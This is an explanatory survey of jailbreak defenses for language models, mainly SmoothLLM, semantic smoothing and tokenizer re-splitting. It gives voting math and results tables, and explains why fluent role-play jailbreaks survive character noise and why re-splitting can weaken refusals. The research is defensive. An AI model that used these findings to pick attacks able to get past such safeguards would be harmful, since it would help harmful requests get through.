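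Such suffixes are hard to find. GCG, the best-known search program of this kind, makes about 256,000 model calls to produce one. The search selects one particular string, and most strings that differ from it by a few characters don't work. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing a small percentage of a suffix's characters often cut the attack success rate by more than a factor of ten. For jailbreaks, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

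### How SmoothLLM works

SmoothLLM, the defense that Robey and colleagues built on this finding, goes through these steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Alter q percent of the characters in each copy at random.
3. Send every copy to the model.
4. Let a judge, which is a separate program, decide for each reply whether the jailbreak worked.
5. Take a majority vote. If at least half of the copies blocked the jailbreak, the defense counts it as blocked.
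6. Return a randomly chosen reply that agrees with the vote.

Step 2 has three versions. Insertion adds a random character after each selected one. Replacement overwrites each selected character with a random one (Robey and colleagues call this a "swap", though no letters change places). A patch overwrites consecutive characters. The edits can fall anywhere in the prompt, because it is unknown whether there is a suffix or where it starts.

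In the tests with suffixes, the judge was a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", and any reply without one of them counted as an answer. Most copies of a harmless question produce an answer under this rule, so the user receives one of those answers. But when the edits were heavy, the models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and the judge wrongly counted this as a successful jailbreak. With few copies, more noise could therefore raise the measured ASR.

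### Why voting helps only above one half

Let α be the chance that a single altered copy blocks the jailbreak. The program alters each copy independently, so the chance that the whole defense succeeds is

sum over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N of C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t)

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the N copies. Each term is the probability that exactly t copies block the jailbreak.

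With N = 11, at least six copies have to block the jailbreak for the majority vote to block it. If each copy blocks it with probability α = 0.7, the vote does so with probability 0.92, which is better than a single copy. If α is 0.4, the vote blocks it with probability only 0.25, which is worse than a single copy. Adding copies moves the vote's probability toward 1 when α is above one half and toward 0 when it is below.

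Even numbers of copies are slightly more favorable because a tie counts as blocked. With two copies, the jailbreak has to work on both, so the defense succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − α)², which is 0.64 even for α = 0.4. Robey and colleagues tested this cheap version with 10% of the characters altered:

| Model | No defense | Insertion | Replacement | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
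| Llama 2 7B | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

Patches protect less, probably because they often miss the suffix. The Llama 2 prompts averaged 168 characters, of which about 96 belonged to the suffix. A 16-character patch therefore lands entirely outside the suffix more than a third of the time, while 16 scattered replacements almost always include at least one inside it.

### The assumption behind the guarantee

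To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "k-unstable". This means that the jailbreak fails if at least k characters of the suffix have changed and works if fewer have. Then α is simply the chance that the random edits change at least k characters of the suffix. If a prompt has m characters, of which s belong to the suffix, and the defense replaces M of them, the chance that exactly i replacements land in the suffix is

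C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

Summing this over every i from k upward gives α almost exactly. The true value is slightly lower because a random replacement is occasionally the original character.

Real suffixes don't have such a sharp limit. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, took 500 harmful requests, generated jailbreaks for Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, and measured how often they still worked after k characters had changed. The success rate fell roughly exponentially. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with replaced characters, the fitted curve was

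ASR(k) ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The last term means that about 1.3% of the attempts would still succeed no matter how many characters changed. For patches, the figure was about 4.3%.

Their certificate therefore uses a weaker assumption. A suffix is "(k, ε)-unstable" if the jailbreak works with probability at most ε once at least k of its characters have changed. This gives the lower bound

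α ≥ (1 − ε) × (chance that at least k edits land in the suffix)

and setting ε to 0 gives essentially the original assumption.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra give the example of an organization that wants to block GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with a probability of at least 95% and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve drops to 5% at k = 5.49, so k is 6. They assume a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and replace 10% of the characters, or 24. At least six of these land in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93. They recommend ten copies, which is more than the voting formula requires, since two already give 99.5%.

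The certificate's voting formula requires the attack success rate for the particular suffix under attack, but the fitted curve is an average over many suffixes. Suppose 95% of suffixes always fail after six changes and the other 5% always survive. The average success rate is again 5%, but no number of copies would raise the defense's success rate above 95%. Measuring each suffix separately would show how much this matters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also note that they tested only 7-billion-parameter models and that the curves may not carry over to others. Their certificate assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense.

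Unlike the certificates for classifiers, which hold for any edits within the stated radius, a SmoothLLM certificate holds only if changing a given number of characters in the adversarial suffix is enough to make the attack fail. Nobody can tell from the prompt alone whether that condition is met.

### Results on the models of the time

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on GCG suffixes and on PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request in fluent language until the target model answers it. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) with ten copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters altered in each copy. The perplexity filter rejects prompts that a language model rates as very unlikely.

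| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

On AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, GCG succeeded against Vicuna 98% of the time and against Llama 2 51% of the time. SmoothLLM with replacements and more than six copies cut both rates to below 1%.

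These were strong results for 2023, but the filter stopped the suffixes just as well without running the protected model several times. SmoothLLM did better than the filter against PAIR, but Vicuna still answered nearly half of the requests.

Part of the drop in PAIR's success rate may come from sampling a new reply rather than from the random character changes. PAIR keeps a prompt because it worked once, and a model that samples its replies may refuse the same prompt the next time. Sending the unaltered prompt several times would show how much of the drop is due to this.

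### The cost to ordinary users

SmoothLLM treats every prompt as a possible attack, so it randomly edits harmless questions too. Robey and colleagues measured the effect on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question. Without the defense, Llama 2 scored 76.7% and Vicuna 77.4%.

| Characters altered | Copies | Llama 2, replacement | Llama 2, patch | Vicuna, replacement | Vicuna, patch |
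|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 63.0% | 66.2% | 65.3% | 68.8% |
| 2% | 20 | 69.2% | 72.6% | 70.7% | 73.2% |
| 5% | 2 | 55.1% | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 64.3% | 70.3% | 66.1% | 71.9% |

The two-copy version seemed to protect well against suffixes for little compute, but with 5% of the characters replaced, Llama 2 scores only 5 points above guessing. Patches do less harm because they leave most of the words intact, but they also gave less protection.

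On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question, both models scored about 33% without the defense. With ten copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters replaced, both scored 23.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Robey and colleagues describe the scores with and without the defense as particularly close on this test, which is fair when 2% of the characters are replaced but hardly at 5%.

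Performance falls even more when a prompt gives detailed instructions. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, report that SmoothLLM lowered accuracy on an instruction-following test from 38.1% to 19.8% for Vicuna, from 61.6% to 31.3% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 63.2% to 44.0% for GPT-3.5. In one example, the prompt asked for a letter in lowercase only. After random edits, Vicuna wrote the letter but did not follow the lowercase rule.

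An obvious remedy is to use the altered copies only for the vote and then answer the original prompt. Robey and colleagues report that a version of this restored instruction-following to the undefended level and still blocked about as many jailbreaks. However, their rule as written answers the original prompt whenever the copies do not produce a harmful reply, including when the edits have just broken a suffix. This would give the attacker the undefended model's answer, so the program they tested presumably worked differently. Lin and colleagues answer the original prompt only if the model answered most of the copies, and otherwise refuse.

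The defense also multiplies the number of model calls by N. The waiting time need not grow as fast, because a graphics processor can handle several copies together. With character replacements, going from two copies to ten raised the time per prompt from 3.7 to 4.2 seconds for Vicuna and from 3.3 to 4.4 seconds for Llama 2. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG takes 90 minutes or more to find a suffix on the same hardware, so the attacker does most of the computing in a single attack. But the service must run the extra copies for every prompt, and nearly all prompts are harmless.

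### Repairing the copies before the model answers

A repair step could reduce the harm to ordinary prompts. In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) hide random words instead of altering characters. They ask the same model to fill the gaps with fluent text that keeps the meaning, then send it the completed prompt and vote as before. If more than 60% of the words are hidden, they delete the gaps instead, because guessing so many words could change the meaning.

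They compared this self-denoising with SmoothLLM and with hiding words but not restoring them. The table shows how often Vicuna 13B recognized and refused a harmful request with each defense. The undefended model's rate is 0% because all the jailbreaks had worked on it.

| Defense | GCG, 5% noise | GCG, 15% | GCG, 30% | PAIR, 5% noise | PAIR, 15% | PAIR, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 86% | 74% | 24% | 62% | 72% | 54% |
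| Hidden words | 88% | 88% | 86% | 52% | 60% | 78% |
| Self-denoising | 92% | 100% | 100% | 52% | 72% | 86% |

With so many altered characters, the model often replied that it did not understand. Ji and colleagues did not count this as a refusal, so SmoothLLM's 24% doesn't mean that the suffixes were working again. Self-denoising can use more noise, which removes more of the jailbreak, because the model still gets a readable prompt. At 5% noise, though, it was no better than SmoothLLM against PAIR.

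Self-denoising also helped a classifier handle misspellings. On film reviews edited by the attack program DeepWordBug, it raised the accuracy of Alpaca, a small language model, from 52.0% to 64.5%, with no loss on clean text. Its main drawback is the extra computation needed to repair and answer every copy.

### Rewriting the prompt instead of adding noise

Semantic smoothing drops the random noise altogether and has a language model reword each copy. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) use seven kinds of rewrite:

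- correct the spelling and grammar
- put the verbs in the past tense
- replace words with synonyms
- translate the prompt
- summarize it
- paraphrase it
- reformat it with headings and lists

Different prompts need different rewrites. Correcting the spelling changes much of a gibberish suffix but barely changes a fluent jailbreak. Summarizing may remove the fictional story around a harmful request, which makes the request plainer. For harmless prompts, the best rewrite changes little. Even a small change can be awkward, as when the past-tense rule turned "Write a detailed review" into "Wrote a detailed review". Ji and colleagues therefore train a small network to choose the rewrite for each prompt. They reward it when the model refuses a jailbreak or answers a harmless prompt correctly.

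Lin and colleagues combine noise with rewriting. Their program alters random characters or words in each copy, applies one of the same seven rewrites, and then takes a vote. They found that character noise works better against GCG and word noise against PAIR, so the program picks between them at random. The table gives ASRs and accuracy on the instruction-following test for two models. AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that combines several jailbreak strategies in fluent text.

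| Model and defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, none | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Vicuna, SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Vicuna, semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Vicuna, noise and rewriting | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5, none | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5, SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
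| Qwen2.5, semantic smoothing | 2.4% | 14% | 46% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5, noise and rewriting | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

Rewriting preserves most of the model's usefulness and blocks more jailbreaks than character noise alone. SmoothLLM protected Qwen2.5 surprisingly little, even against suffixes. When Lin and colleagues removed the rewriting step from their own defense on Qwen2.5, the attack success rate for suffixes rose from 1.0% to 10.3%. Suffixes may have survived the noise in those successful attacks, or the judge may have scored replies to garbled text as answers.

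The two rewriting defenses in the table use a trained network to pick each rewrite, and much of their advantage comes from that network. When rewrites were chosen at random instead, noise and rewriting left Qwen2.5 with an ASR of 52% against AutoDAN-Turbo, about the same as with SmoothLLM. The network is trained on examples of jailbreaks, so it may work less well on kinds missing from its training data.

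The word "guaranteed" in the paper's title refers to a condition on α that applies to any defense of this type. To keep the chance of failure at or below δ, it is enough that

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

For ten copies and δ = 0.05, α has to be at least 0.89. The exact voting formula already gives 95% at α = 0.7, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight. More importantly, nobody knows α for a new jailbreak, so the condition describes when voting works but doesn't guarantee that it will.

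Robey and colleagues found that attackers who took SmoothLLM into account were no more successful against it than attackers who didn't. But Lin and colleagues found that such attackers were slightly to moderately more successful against most smoothing defenses.

### Why fluent jailbreaks survive

If random character changes break the adversarial suffix in a prompt, only the bare request remains, and the model refuses it. A fluent jailbreak has no separate part to break, because the deception lies in the meaning of the whole text. For example, it might wrap the request in a story or ask the model to play a character without rules.

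Random typos leave that meaning mostly intact, since large language models can read much misspelled text correctly. In the SmoothLLM certificate, k is then larger than the number of edits, so the calculated α is zero. The other versions have a similar problem. A model that fills the gaps in a role-play prompt tends to restore the role-play, and a faithful paraphrase is meant to keep the meaning.

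Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested this on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and GitHub, and derived the expected failure of each defense before looking at the results. SmoothLLM made ten copies of each prompt and altered 10% of the characters in each copy. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR).

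| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Self-denoising | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 36% | 32% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 28% | 62.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.33% | 15.17% | 10.66% | 16.00% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defense. Four models refused all 100 prompts without a defense, and none of the three defenses made the other two safe. Only self-denoising on Granite produced a large improvement, halving the attack success rate. The same method raised the rate on Phi-4, though that increase could be due to chance.

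SmoothLLM made Phi-4 answer 38 of the prompts instead of 24. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise disturbs the surface features that the model learned to associate with refusing, which would make it answer some borderline prompts it would otherwise refuse. The vote may add to this effect because it favors the model's more frequent response to each prompt. By the voting formula, a jailbreak that works on 70% of single tries gets through a vote of ten copies 85% of the time. Neither explanation has direct evidence. The increase is only just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), and the study made 30 comparisons between defended and undefended models, so the increase might be due to chance.

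These results are less favorable than those for PAIR, where every smoothing defense lowered the ASR. One difference is that the public prompts were not found by searching against the tested model, so their success depended less on luck that a second try could undo. The models are also newer, and for four of them the ASR could not go any lower.

The audit did not include adversarial suffixes, the attack SmoothLLM was designed to stop. The most recent model in Lin and colleagues' suffix tests is Qwen2.5 7B, and GCG already succeeded much less often against it than against Vicuna. It is therefore still unclear how much random noise would add to current models' protection against suffixes.

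## Re-splitting the prompt into different tokens as a jailbreak defense

One jailbreak defense changes how the tokenizer splits a prompt into tokens but leaves every character in place. It is milder than SmoothLLM, which breaks adversarial suffixes by changing characters at random and so also adds typos to ordinary questions. The defense needs no judge or second model, and the protected model has to run only once per prompt.

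### How one word can have several splits

Byte-pair encoding keeps a ranked list of the merges used to build its vocabulary. To encode a word, the tokenizer starts from single characters and repeatedly applies the highest-ranked merge that fits, until none does. The same word therefore always gets the same split.

Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, use the word "unrelated" as an example. Eight merges build it, in this order:

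1. r + e → re
2. a + t → at
3. e + d → ed
4. u + n → un
5. at + ed → ated
6. re + l → rel
7. rel + ated → related
8. un + related → unrelated

The full list has other merges that could apply to this word, such as l + at, but these eight are enough to show the method.

BPE-dropout changes BPE only by skipping merges at random. At every step, the tokenizer skips each available merge with probability p and applies the highest-ranked one that remains. A skipped merge can become available again at the next step. If the tokenizer skips all the available merges in a step, it stops and keeps the pieces it has.

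With p = 0, this is ordinary byte-pair encoding, and "unrelated" becomes a single token. With p = 0.4, one possible draw goes like this:

| Pieces so far | Available merges | Skipped | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| u n r e l a t e d | r+e, a+t, e+d, u+n | r+e | a+t |
| u n r e l at e d | r+e, e+d, u+n | none | r+e |
| u n re l at e d | e+d, u+n, re+l | e+d | u+n |
| un re l at e d | e+d, re+l | e+d | re+l |
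| un rel at e d | e+d | e+d | none (stop) |

The model then receives the five tokens "un", "rel", "at", "e" and "d". With p = 1, the tokenizer skips every merge and the model receives nine single letters. In all three cases the tokens spell "unrelated". A nine-letter word has eight gaps between its letters, so it can be split in 2⁸ = 256 ways, or fewer if the vocabulary lacks some of the pieces.

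### Why a new split can break a suffix

A search program such as GCG finds a jailbreak suffix by testing how the model responds to an exact sequence of tokens. If the tokenizer splits the same characters differently, the model looks up different vectors, and usually more of them. The suffix may then stop working, because the search never tested the new token sequence.

Re-splitting should disrupt ordinary text less than it disrupts an adversarial string. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out that misspellings and similar irregularities already break words apart in the training data, so a model has had some training in reading "study" and "ing" as "studying". It has had no such training with a string of gibberish.

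### Results on three chat models

Jain and colleagues tested this defense, which they call retokenization, on 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, Guanaco and Falcon. They used GCG to find 20-token suffixes that worked on Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried dropout rates of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Because the splits are random, they averaged four runs. A rate of 0.4 worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco. The table shows how often each model answered harmful requests, with and without a suffix.

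| Model | Suffix, standard split | Suffix, p = 0.4 | No suffix, standard split | No suffix, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

Re-splitting made the suffixes less effective on Vicuna and Guanaco, but about half of them still worked. Falcon answered most harmful requests without any suffix, so the suffixes had little effect for the defense to remove.

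Other defenses worked much better against the same attack. When ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt first, the ASR fell to 5% for Vicuna and 33% for Guanaco, close to the rates without a suffix. Changing characters also seems to disrupt suffixes more than re-splitting does, though the tests used different models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that insertions or patches affecting 10% of a suffix can bring the ASR below 1%.

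To measure the effect on ordinary requests, Jain and colleagues used AlpacaEval, in which one language model compares another's answers with reference answers. At p = 0.4, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.4% to 47.6%, and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. Paraphrasing lowered Vicuna's performance by about 10%. Re-splitting also makes every prompt longer in tokens, which uses up more of the model's context window.

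A higher re-splitting rate p can make a prompt hard to understand. In one example, Vicuna answered a request about counterfeit money when the request included a suffix and was split into tokens the standard way. At p = 0.4 it refused, and at p = 0.8 it replied that it wasn't sure what the user was asking.

Jain and colleagues also tried a suffix that the tokenizer could barely re-split. With the defense on, it did no better than the original suffix against Vicuna and Guanaco. This is a weak test of the defense against an adaptive attacker, though, because the search for the suffix was run without the defense.

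### Re-splitting can weaken refusals too

The last two columns of the table suggest that the defense can make a model answer more harmful requests when there is no attack. Vicuna answered 6% of these requests with the standard split and 11% with the random one. The effect is small at p = 0.4, and Falcon answered fewer with the random split. But Jain and colleagues report that re-splitting generally made the models answer more harmful requests without an attack. As the dropout rate rose, Guanaco began answering about as many harmful requests without a suffix as with one.

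They checked by hand that the replies were coherent, so the increase did not come just from counting confused output as answers. Their explanation is that the models had learned to refuse harmful requests in the standard split and were worse at refusing them when the split changed. Refusal training normally uses the standard tokenizer, so a model may understand a re-split request without connecting it to the requests it learned to refuse.

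If that is right, the defense may stop someone who has used hours of computing to find an adversarial suffix, but it gives an ordinary harmful request a slightly better chance of succeeding. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how common these suffixes are among the harmful prompts a service receives.

A system could avoid this tradeoff by running each prompt with both splits and answering only if the model refuses neither version. The ASR would then be at most the lower of the two splits' rates, which for Vicuna is 52% with a suffix and 6% without one. Jain and colleagues did not test this method, which would double the number of model calls and could cause more refusals of harmless prompts.

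Later papers still use re-splitting for comparison. *LightDefense* (2025) includes it among its baselines, with p = 0.2, and *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) uses it to represent defenses that alter the prompt.

### How well newer models understand unusual splits

How much re-splitting worsens answers for ordinary users depends on how well the model handles combinations of tokens that were rare or absent in its training. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, giving each model the same questions in the standard split, in a random finer split and as single characters. The table shows the average share of its original performance that each model kept.

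| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models with the best scores on normal text also handled unusual splits best. This fits the math tests by Zhuo and colleagues, in which extra splits alone did little harm to two larger models. However, some losses on individual tests were much larger than the average. With random splits, Llama's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 82.0% to 70.3%, and OLMo's on easy science questions fell from 85.4% to 48.4%. Finer splits generally did more damage.

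Re-splitting prompts made answers to open-ended requests slightly worse. A judge compared each model's answers to re-split prompts with the same model's answers to normally split prompts, so a 50% win rate would mean no difference. The win rate for re-split prompts was 46.3% for Qwen, 44.3% for Llama and 47.9% for OLMo.

An unusual split can even improve a model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 normally splits long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as commas do, its accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

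Zheng and colleagues then tested how well models process re-split text. Llama 3.1 repeated a re-split word correctly 92% of the time. But when given a word with a real typo and a correctly spelled word in an unusual split, it identified the misspelled one only 55.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The model could therefore barely distinguish re-split words from typos, even though re-splitting changes no letters.

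The version of Llama without instruction tuning recognized the words almost as well (90.8%) but had trouble writing. Models at this stage of training continue a text in the same style, so they imitated the misspellings they seemed to detect and produced words like "haviin". Instruction tuning separates the user's message from the reply, and Zheng and colleagues found that this separation made fluent answers possible.

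These results suggest that re-splitting would reduce a stronger model's performance on ordinary tasks less than it reduced Vicuna's. But it may also disrupt attacks on a stronger model less, because a model that can put "un", "rel" and "ated" back together may be able to do the same with the pieces of a suffix. Zheng and colleagues measured performance on ordinary tasks, so their results don't show whether this happens.

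### Training models on random splits

Provilkov and colleagues designed BPE-dropout for training translation models, not as a defense. They usually set p = 0.1 and went back to the standard split after training. Under the standard split, a common string of letters mostly appears inside longer tokens, so the model gets little practice with that string as a token on its own. Random splits provide that practice. They make sentences about 1.25 times as long in tokens during training but hardly affect the speed of the finished model.

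The method raised translation scores by up to 2.3 BLEU points, with the largest gains on small training sets. It also reduced the harm from random typos, although the models had never trained on any. Provilkov and colleagues gave each word in the test text a 10% chance of a dropped, added or replaced letter. These typos lowered the score of the standard German-to-English model by 3.0 points and that of the model trained with random splits by 2.2. For English to French, with 4 million training sentences, the drops were 3.1 and 1.7 points.

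The rate p has to stay fairly low. Models trained with a high p could not translate, because the standard split used at inference was too different from the nearly letter-by-letter splits in their training data. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) likewise recommends moderate rates for the further training of large language models.

BPE-dropout is awkward to add to an existing model, since it needs the tokenizer's merge list and can produce pieces that are missing from the model's vocabulary. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *StochasTok*, work from the finished tokens instead:

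1. Encode the text in the standard way.
2. Pick a token at random and replace it with two shorter tokens from the vocabulary that spell the same string, if such a pair exists.
3. Repeat this for a set number of steps, by default a tenth of the number of tokens.

Sims and colleagues gave two small models the words "The chef sighed and put the", split into tokens in six different ways. The model trained with StochasTok continued with "dish on the table" for five of the six splits, while the model with standard training began its continuations with five different words across the six. The largest model in their experiments was GPT-2, so the results don't show how much the method would help larger models.

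### Random splits and chosen splits

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, compared random splits with splits that a search had chosen to cause errors. They trained a Llama model with about a billion parameters to answer questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words contains the most n's. After standard training, the model's accuracy was 94.0% on the standard split, 64.2% on random splits and 6.1% on splits chosen by the search. The gap between random and chosen splits resembles the one between random and chosen typos.

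Training on random splits nearly eliminated the average drop in accuracy they caused. With a moderate number of extra splits in training, accuracy on random splits stayed within about a point of accuracy on standard splits, which did not fall. The best method also kept 69.6% accuracy against splits chosen to cause errors. This improvement was far larger than the one Pruthi and colleagues got from training BERT on random typos, perhaps because re-splitting never adds or removes a letter.

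Covering more of the possible splits helped here too. StochasTok can't turn "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because it divides tokens in two and neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues therefore sampled evenly from all splits of a given size, which protected better against chosen splits than StochasTok did.

When Steger and colleagues used many random splits in the initial training of a very small model, its perplexity on normally split text rose from 30 to 53, meaning it predicted such text less well. Using the splits only in later training avoided this. For models that can't be retrained, they tried putting ten re-split examples in the prompt. This raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on re-split letter questions from 70.3% to about 82%, but added less than 5 percentage points on the other tasks.

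These tests all used questions with a right answer, and none measured refusals. In 2023, Jain and colleagues suggested that training with BPE-dropout might teach a model to refuse harmful requests as reliably when they are re-split as when they are split normally. More recent evidence is discouraging. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) found that broken-up words can weaken refusals in five open models. They also found that three public safety training datasets contained no deliberately broken-up prompts, and that further safety training did not reliably solve the problem.
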